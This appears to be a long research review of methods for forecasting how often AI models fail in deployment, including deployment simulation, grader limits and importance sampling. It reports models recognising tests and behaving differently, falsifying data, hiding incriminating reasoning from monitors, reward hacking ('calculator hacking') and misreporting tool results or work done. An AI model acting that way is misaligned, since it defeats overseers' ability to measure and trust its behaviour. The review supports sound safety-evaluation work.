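Publicly disclosed incidents come without the total number of conversations, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. A developer can estimate the rate by grading a random sample of its own conversations and dividing the number of failures by the number graded. But it can do this only after release, and it needs an estimate beforehand to decide whether to release the model. Developers have mostly relied on tests for this, which are a poor guide to failure rates.

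### Why tests give misleading rates

Testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, consists of real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content for 6.7% of the set's prompts on that subject, but in only 0.11% of its answers to ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average use.

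The ratio between the failure rate on hard prompts and the rate in real use varies, so developers can't convert one to the other by dividing by a fixed number. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of hard prompts that led to hateful content fell nearly eightfold, from 15.9% to 2.1%, while the rate in real use fell by only about half, from 38 to 18 per 100,000 answers. On extremism, none of four successive models failed on any hard prompt, although all four produced some extremist content for users.

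Tests also cover only the failures somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's hard prompts covered nine of the 20 kinds of failure it was tracking in real conversations.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If it recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, the measured failure rate will be a tenth of what it would be if it recognised none. Testing can also overstate the failure rate, because a model may be careless if it takes the environment to be a toy one.

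Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. In one such evaluation, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after the company trained it not to act covertly against instructions. OpenAI cautioned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the result.

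The problem was worse for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% interval for Astra's rate is narrow, about 0.10% to 0.27%. But across Apollo's tests, references to being evaluated appeared in Astra's written reasoning in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Apollo had the same difficulty with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to a forum post by Ivanov.

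### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replaces test prompts with real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages to the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
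2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, using an automated audit.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known failures, fix the instructions for grading each kind, and count how often each one occurs. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

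The sample represents what users ask, and running more conversations improves coverage without anyone writing new tests. The unit is one answer, so a long conversation is more likely to enter the sample than a short one. The results also don't directly measure the share of users or conversations affected.

The new model writes only one answer in each conversation, and everything before it comes from the old model. The simulation therefore cannot show how users would respond to the new model or how a small error might grow over several exchanges. Williams and colleagues simulated several exchanges in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

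The method was tested on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. Of the 20 kinds of failure, 11 were harmful content or conversation, such as harassment and encouraging delusions, and nine were dishonest or otherwise unwanted behaviour, such as inventing the results of a search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers.

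For the three earlier models, the real rates were already available when the researchers made their predictions. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. GPT-5.4 had already been released by then, so these final forecasts could not have informed the decision to release it.

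### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment simulation did best at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with hard prompts on the nine kinds of failure that both covered, over three successive releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those cases, and hard prompts did so in 7.

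This comparison is based on little evidence. The methods gave different results in five of the 13 cases, and simulation was right in all five. Three of the five were for extremism, where hard prompts produced no failures for any model and so predicted no change. Without those three, simulation's advantage is two cases. Only four of the 13 cases involved the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. Simulation was right in all four, and hard prompts in two. Across all 27 changes, large and small, simulation was right 20 times and hard prompts 16 times.

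The forecasts of the rates themselves were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows rates per 100,000 answers for 10 of the 20 kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
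|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have done work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
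| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But a developer could have made a forecast without running a simulation, by assuming that every rate would stay the same. Based on the published rates, the median error of that forecast across all 20 kinds of failure would have been a factor of about 1.5, about the same as simulation's. Its largest error would have been a factor of five, compared with 21 for simulation.

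Before seeing the results, the researchers had chosen a formal test of whether simulation was better than this simple assumption. For each kind of failure, they calculated how improbable the observed count was under each forecast. The score is

−(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of failures in N answers. A lower score is better. They then took the average difference in score between the methods. If the methods were equally good, each of the 20 differences would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the researchers tried every combination of signs and counted how many gave an average at least as favourable to simulation. The answer was 66% (p = 0.66). The test therefore gives no support to the claim that simulation is better overall.

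This score gives most weight to common failures. Most of simulation's losses came from made-up facts and calculator hacking, and most of its gains from misstated tool results. Because so few kinds of failure determine the average, the test also can't show that simulation is worse.

Simulation had a lower error than assuming no change from the previous model for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first group because large changes matter most for decisions about release. However, this comparison favours simulation, because the error of a no-change forecast equals the size of the change, so selecting large changes selects the cases where that forecast did badly. Developers also don't know in advance which rates will change. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want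 to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports the success in predicting direction but not the failed test against the previous model's rates.

In a second formal test, the researchers compared simulation with estimates from hard prompts, which they made by fitting a line relating each earlier model's results on hard prompts to its real rate. Simulation scored better on six of nine kinds of failure, with a p-value of 0.047. The p-value had been 0.006 with the forecasts as registered in April, before the researchers corrected a programming error that had weakened the hard-prompt estimates. Since they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they say the result should not be called confirmatory. They also found a copying error that had also favoured simulation. GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts had been copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous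 model's rates look like a worse forecast than they were.

### Calculator hacking

The largest error was for a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used ChatGPT's web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model does something that earns credit in training without doing what its developers wanted.

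For GPT-5.4, simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 answers, but the observed rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a more than sixfold drop, but the behaviour became about three times as common.

The forecast was based on few detections, but chance cannot explain an error this large. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If the forecast came from about 200,000 answers, its rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three detections. The 95% interval would then be roughly 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, far below 35.2.

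Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, again in the simulated environment. Comparing this rerun with the forecast and the observed rate splits the error into two factors:

observed / forecast = (observed / rerun) × (rerun / forecast)

In the first factor, the model and the mix of conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the environment. For instance, the simulated browser may not work like the real one. In the second factor, the model and environment are the same, but the conversations come from GPT-5.4's users in one case and GPT-5.2's in the other. The two factors can partly cancel, so a small total error doesn't prove that each contributes little error.

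With a perfect environment, the largest error for any kind of failure would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated answers with different software from what ChatGPT uses to serve its users. They say they have since fixed this, but the paper does not include GPT-5.4 forecasts redone with the new software.

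The rerun requires conversations from the new model, so a developer cannot do it before release. But before release, the developer could replay the current model's own conversations and compare the failure rates in the replay with that model's observed rates. A large difference would show that the environment was unrealistic, at least for that kind of failure.

The mix of conversations also matters, because failure rates change while a model is in use. For the typical kind of failure, the rate varied more over a single model's life than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI updating the model's instructions rather than from users. Williams and colleagues used past conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have been better. Before release, OpenAI estimated GPT-5.5's rates of disallowed content from recent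 GPT-5.4 conversations, and again warned that the mix shifts over time.

### What the measured rates cover

The 1.3 million conversations come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so they are not a random sample of everything people do with those models. The researchers left out temporary chats, OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and use through Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) or the API, which lets other companies build on the models. They also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons.

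Weighting cannot correct for these exclusions. Suppose the sample covers 60% of all answers and the failure rate among them is 10 per 100,000. If the rate is 50 per 100,000 in the other 40%, the overall rate is 26 per 100,000. Checking the forecasts after release would not reveal this gap, because the check leaves out the same conversations.

The check also cannot reveal most errors by the graders, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the observed rate. If a grader misses half of all failures, both figures will be half what they should be, and the forecast may look perfect. False alarms can also make a bad forecast look good. Suppose the simulated model fails 2 times in 100,000 and the real one 10 times, and the grader adds 20 false alarms to each count. The measured rates would be 22 and 30 per 100,000, so a fivefold error would look like a factor of about 1.4.

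OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. But the paper doesn't report the graders' sensitivity or specificity, so readers cannot correct the rates for false alarms and missed cases. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, provided the graders make similar errors on each model.

That condition may fail for dishonest behaviour, because the graders read the model's written reasoning. The made-up facts category, for instance, covers cases where the reasoning indicates that a claim is false but the answer presents it as true. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would have a lower measured rate even if it made up just as many facts.

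OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than that of earlier models to contain incriminating information, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. According to Transformer, Tomek Korbak, who helped develop deployment simulation, said he was "deeply worried" by this trend.

### Whether models recognise a simulation

Real conversations contain fewer clues that a model is being tested. To measure this, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also used a separate monitor to detect "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model is being graded or overseen.

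| Source of the records | Labelled as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Most of the tests were identifiable by obvious features, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

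The first measure shows what a model can tell when asked, not whether it noticed during the conversation. The second covers only what the model writes down. This comparison was also an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations, and the older model's style might be a clue.

Agents are harder to simulate because they change things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to generate plausible results for each tool call.

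The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex. A GPT-5.4 judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. They then gave the tool simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to other services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

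OpenAI later used the same approach to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor checked for serious misbehaviour that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). Astra's rate was about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 0.3 to 0.7, assuming the two sets of flags were independent.

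But the monitor relied on the models' reasoning. If it was half as likely to detect serious misbehaviour by Astra as by the other model, the two models' true rates would be about the same. OpenAI doesn't report the monitor's sensitivity for each model on these tasks.

Astra also seemed to recognise this simulation more often than chat models had recognised theirs. In 9.6% of tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The exclusion removes only tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion.

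OpenAI considers the choices of the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, better evidence of realism because the original records came from a mix of models. The judge mistook Astra's simulated attempt for the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was fairly realistic but still distinguishable from the real attempt. A more capable model might notice clues that the judge missed.

### What outsiders can check

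OpenAI built the models, chose and graded the conversations, and compared its own forecasts with the results. It registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts on a public site, so outsiders can confirm what it predicted and when. They can't check the observed rates, because the conversations are private and the company releases only totals.

Outsiders can run a similar simulation on WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

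The results with WildChat were less accurate than with recent private data but still useful. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use.

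Individual estimates can be far off. With all five models included, 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure related to tool use or longer tasks as for the rest. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

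Sample size also limits these estimates. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 100,000 answers is still consistent with a rate as high as 3 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 produced extremism in 4.6 of every 100,000 answers, so an auditor checking 100,000 answers would expect only four or five cases, even if WildChat matched real use perfectly.

Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without it, Sheahan and Carroll's average error for dishonest and similar behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Auditors can therefore estimate some kinds of failure from the answers and tool calls alone, but they need the reasoning to estimate others.

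AI companies cannot share their users' conversations with each other, so a public set can also help compare their models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a testing tool made by Anthropic, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

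These rates come from old public prompts and were judged without fixed categories, so they do not estimate how often any company's model fails in real use. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. They also did not check WildChat against other companies' private data. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models best because it consists of ChatGPT conversations, and other developers would have to publish similar comparisons to settle this.

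### Failures too rare to appear

Deployment simulation can also look for new kinds of failure, but only fairly common ones. In the GPT-5.4 study, the researchers assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 answers. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance that any would appear fewer than ten times, which leaves at most a 0.5% chance for each kind.

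By the Poisson distribution, a failure has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times when its expected count is 20. The lowest rate they could rule out was therefore

20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%

or about 1 in 35,000 answers. This is nearly seven times the rule-of-three bound for 700,000 answers, because the audit needs ten examples instead of one and has to allow for several kinds at once.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of failure. This is good evidence that none was more common than 1 in 35,000 only if the audit finds every failure that appears ten times. OpenAI knows of one new failure from this period, calculator hacking, and a retrospective simulation of GPT-5.1's release showed that the audit would have caught it. But one success out of one gives a 95% interval of 2.5% to 100% for the audit's sensitivity, and calculator hacking was unusually common in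 GPT-5.1.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear at all. In a simulation of 1 million, the expected number is 0.1, so the chance of at least one case is

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

The developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. To expect 20 cases, as this audit requires, it would need 200 million. Even a grader with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would flag about 2,000 harmless conversations among those 200 million.

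Such a failure would still occur about 100 times a month in a model with a billion monthly conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the riskiest conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, and OpenAI already uses classifiers to pick out conversations worth examining. But heavier sampling would not help with failures caused by a new tool or ability, because conversations with older models may contain nothing that would trigger them.

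## Making rare AI failures common enough to count

Failures occur in deployment simulation at their natural rate, so very rare ones hardly appear. A developer who controls the model can instead alter it to make the failure common, count failures in the altered model, and use that count to estimate the rate in the original.

Most methods of this kind keep the prompt fixed and estimate its elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer from the model shows the failure.

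### What direct counting costs

As in a survey, the precision of a direct estimate depends on how many cases turn up. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the rate takes about 100 failures. If each rollout fails with probability p, the number of rollouts needed is

n ≈ 100/p

Observing 100 failures takes an average of a million rollouts if the failure occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, and a billion if it occurs once in 10 million. Setting an upper bound on the rate takes far fewer rollouts, but a developer who knows only that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 cannot tell whether safety training cut it from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000.

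### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means sampling from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then reweighting the results to recover its probability under the original one. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes the output y, and q(y) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it is not. The failure rate of the original model is

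P = Σ p(y) × h(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) changes nothing:

P = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs of the altered model. The developer can therefore sample n outputs from that model and calculate

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) × h(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

A failure that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the original gets a weight of 0.001. The weights are straightforward to calculate with access to both models, because each model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in an output, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output.

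Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 rollouts, the altered model fails in 10%, and every failure has the same weight. That weight must be 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. The only uncertainty is in the altered model's failure rate, which has a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1 × n)) after n rollouts. To get this error down to 10%, the developer needs 900 rollouts, about 90 of them failures, instead of the million needed with the original model.

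In practice the weights vary, because small differences between the models multiply over the length of an output. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 tokens, the standard deviation of the log weight is 1, and if log weights are roughly normal, the developer needs about 2,600 rollouts. Over 900 tokens, the standard deviation is 3, and the developer needs about 8 million rollouts, eight times as many as direct counting requires.

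### When the altered model misses a form of the failure

Importance sampling is unbiased if the altered model can produce every failure the original can. Even then, an estimate may miss failures that are possible under the altered model but too improbable to appear in the sample.

Suppose a failure has two forms. The original model produces form A twice in 100,000 rollouts and form B eight times, so the true rate is 10 per 100,000. The altered model produces A in 10% of rollouts but B only once in 100,000. In 900 rollouts, the developer will see about 90 failures of form A, each with a weight of 0.0002, and almost certainly none of form B. The estimate will be 2 per 100,000, a fifth of the true rate, with a standard error of about 10%, and the developer will not be able to tell from the sample that form B is missing.

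About one time in 110, the 900 rollouts will include a B. Its weight is 8, so it alone adds nearly 900 per 100,000 to the estimate, which is then about 90 times too high. The estimator is unbiased in the sense that its errors average out over endless repetitions, but a developer who runs it once will usually get an estimate five times too low.

As a precaution, defensive sampling draws a fixed share of whole rollouts from the original model's distribution. If that share is one tenth, no weight can exceed 10. This limits how far an estimate can overshoot, but it doesn't make form B noticeably more likely to appear.

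### Steering the model's activations

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make failures more common by changing a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. To find the direction associated with refusing, they average the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. Removing part of the activations' component along this direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often. For other failures, they add to the activations a vector built from answers that show the failure and answers that don't.

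Strong steering produces more failures but also more variable weights. Two methods can reduce this variation by bringing the altered model closer to the original. One averages the two models' probabilities at each token, which keeps every original output possible. The other lets the steered model write only the opening and the original model write the rest. Tokens after the switch have a ratio of 1 and add no variation to the weights, which should help when the first few words decide whether a model complies. The settings are chosen by using a small trial run to find the altered model closest to the original model's distribution of failures.

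They tested five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). For comparison, they generated 10,000 ordinary answers to each request. Importance sampling matched these direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested two of the models on prompts that invite flattery or made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

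The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the reference of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average, so the measured rate can easily be wrong by a factor of several. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise. They also left out requests with no failures in the reference, which biases the comparison. If a request has a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the reference has about a 10% chance of containing any failures, and when it does, the measured rate is at least 1 in 10,000. A correct estimate would then look at least ten times too low. Some of the estimated rates are far too small to check directly, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. The steered model may simply have missed the forms in which Phi-4 would comply.

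Automatic grading adds another uncertainty. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when it always chose the most probable next token. The share that drew at least one harmful answer rose to 74% when the model was sampled 10,000 times per request. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The true share may still be high, but a person would have to read the flagged answers to confirm it.

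The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues did not test reasoning models or conversations with several exchanges.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit-path extrapolation avoids weights. At each token, the developer blends the log-probabilities of the original model and a less safe variant, such as one from before safety training. Failures become rarer as the blend moves towards the original model. The developer measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to the original model.

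Suppose the rate is 10% at six steps from the original model, 3.2% at five steps and 1% at four. It falls by a factor of about 3.2 per step, so four steps later, at the original model, it should be about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. A small error in that factor compounds over the four steps. If the factor were 4, the original model's rate would be about 1 in 26,000.

The first test used Qwen 3 4B, an open model, and a variant with its refusals removed. The task was to distinguish harmful prompts that the model obeyed at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it never obeyed. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts. But this mainly shows that the method can rank prompts by risk, because an estimator that made every rate ten times too high would score just as well.

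The line may not be straight. The rate has to level off near 100%, so a line fitted there is too shallow and gives an estimate that is too high. If the failure has several forms, the curve bends the other way. In the example with forms A and B, form A dominates at every blend where failures are common. If form B's rate barely changes along the path, the extended line gives only A's 2 per 100,000, so extrapolation can miss a form just as importance sampling can.

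### One amplified batch

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get both the rate and the slope from a single set of labelled rollouts. Their method starts with a base model and a version fine-tuned (trained further) to avoid the failure. At each token it forms

log p_α = log p_base + α × (log p_base − log p_tuned) + constant

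where the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the base model. Positive values continue past the base model in the same direction, reversing the effect of the fine-tuning and then exaggerating the reversal.

To choose α, Reichherzer and colleagues generate 128 unlabelled rollouts at each of a series of values and measure how far the model's outputs have moved from the base model's. From the shape of the resulting curve, they infer where the log failure rate is probably still rising linearly with α. They then label rollouts at only one value in that range, usually 1,024 of them.

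The slope comes from the failures in that batch. The failure rate at α is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing outputs. Differentiating its logarithm gives

slope = average over failures of d log p_α(y)/dα

For each failure, the term being averaged is its score, the speed at which its log-probability changes with α. The two models' token probabilities, which sampling has already produced, are enough to calculate it. If P* is the failure rate at the measured point α* and s is the average score, the estimate at any other point β is

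P(β) = P* × e^((β − α*) × s)

In one test, the open model Qwen3-8B has to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through the comparison's timing. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 rollouts failed, or 12.1%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away from that setting. If the average score were 1.5 (an invented figure), its failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or about 3 per 100,000. If that average were 10% too high, the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 2.3.

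The method's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of 41 failure rates, the lowest of which was a few in 100,000. This is strong validation by the standards of the field, because every direct count contained at least five failures and a program rather than a language model did the grading. However, requiring five failures limits the result to rates that direct counting could measure. In a separate run with stricter rules for choosing α, the method gave no answer for 7 of 23 test cases.

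With the same number of labels, a line fitted to four points was off by a median factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for the slope from a single batch. The single-batch estimate depends heavily on measuring in the right place. When the measurement was taken one step further along the path, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three.

The same batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate, which Reichherzer and colleagues use as a cross-check. Both approaches worked well for short expressions, where failures take one form, but whole functions were harder. The table shows five of the 12 results for functions, as ratios of the estimate to the direct count. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared in the amplified batch.

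| Programming task and model version | Direct count per 100,000 | Extrapolation | Importance sampling | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 329, later version | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| Task 502, training step 8 | 10 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| Task 502, training step 9 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Task 329, earlier version | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Task 400, later version | 19 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

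When coverage was low, importance sampling sometimes gave estimates that were far too low, by a factor of 77 in the first row. Its estimate in the second row was 11 times too high, which can happen when the sample includes one rare failure with a large weight. Extrapolation did better in these cases because it doesn't need the amplified batch to contain the original model's own failures, but it does assume that all failures follow the same line. For task 502, every directly counted failure at steps 8 and 9 used a safe function to load a file but didn't handle an error properly. The fine-tuning had targeted a different mistake, using an unsafe loading function. The close agreement at step 8 may therefore be partly luck, and the estimate at step 9 was about eight times too low.

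A developer can't calculate coverage for a failure it has never seen in the original model. In another experiment, importance sampling had a median error of only 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. The batch used for that estimate lacked the output that had supplied 99.1% of the estimate from a less amplified batch.

The method needs both models' full token probabilities, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only versions of Qwen3-8B on short pieces of code. The method mainly reduces labelling. For the short expressions, they labelled about 14,300 rollouts, compared with 56,100 for importance sampling with a labelled search for the best α. But they generated 50,200 rollouts in all, so the method saves little when a program can grade outputs with almost no effort.

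### Training the altered model

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the altered model by training its weights. They guide the training with a substitute score that rises as an output gets closer to the event, so they don't need examples of it. A penalty for moving away from the original model becomes stronger whenever the importance weights become too uneven.

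The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities could be established independently. Many only require a particular token to appear. For events like these with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. On the small model GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. That is imprecise, but direct sampling would need about 300 million rollouts without an event just to put an upper bound of one in 100 million on the rate.

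The largest model tested, Gemma-2, has about 2.6 billion parameters. Applying the method to a realistic failure would also need a suitable substitute score. Such a score is easy to write for the appearance of a word but much harder to write for an agent deleting the wrong database.

### Searching for the prompts that cause failures

The cross-entropy method can make failures more common by changing the prompts instead of the model. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply it to templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. They sample the versions uniformly, then increase the probability of the names and numbers that occurred in failures, weighting each failure by its original probability divided by its current one. After several rounds, they use importance sampling over prompts to estimate the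 average failure rate.

This works because the failures are concentrated. For one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. If uniform sampling chose that fraction one time in 20 (an invented figure), choosing it 82% of the time instead would make failures about 13 times as common.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. On another template, the saving for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a factor of between 3.7 and 16, depending on how many answers Kim and colleagues combined by majority vote. The method needs only the models' answers, so outsiders can use it. Kim and colleagues could check it well because they had run the models on every version of each template.

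"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The measured failure rates, which exclude combinations of model and template with too few failures, were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The method can't adjust the prompts until it has found a failure, and at five nines, a first round of 10,000 prompts would have only about a 10% chance of producing a failure.

### Subset simulation

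Engineers have long used subset simulation to estimate how often structures fail. It breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

Each level is an event that includes the next, more extreme one. Suppose the failure is an answer of more than 10,000 words. The developer samples prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest answers, and makes small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that makes the answer shorter than the shortest one kept. The developer then keeps the longest 10% of the new answers and repeats the process. If the answers reach 10,000 words after five steps, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With 20,000 samples per level, this takes about 100,000 samples instead of 10 million.

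The method needs a graded measure of how close an output is to failing. Length provides one, but many failures either happen or don't. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how close an input's internal representation in a neural network is to those of known failures. Because closeness and failure don't match perfectly, it then multiplies the estimate by the measure's positive predictive value and divides by its sensitivity.

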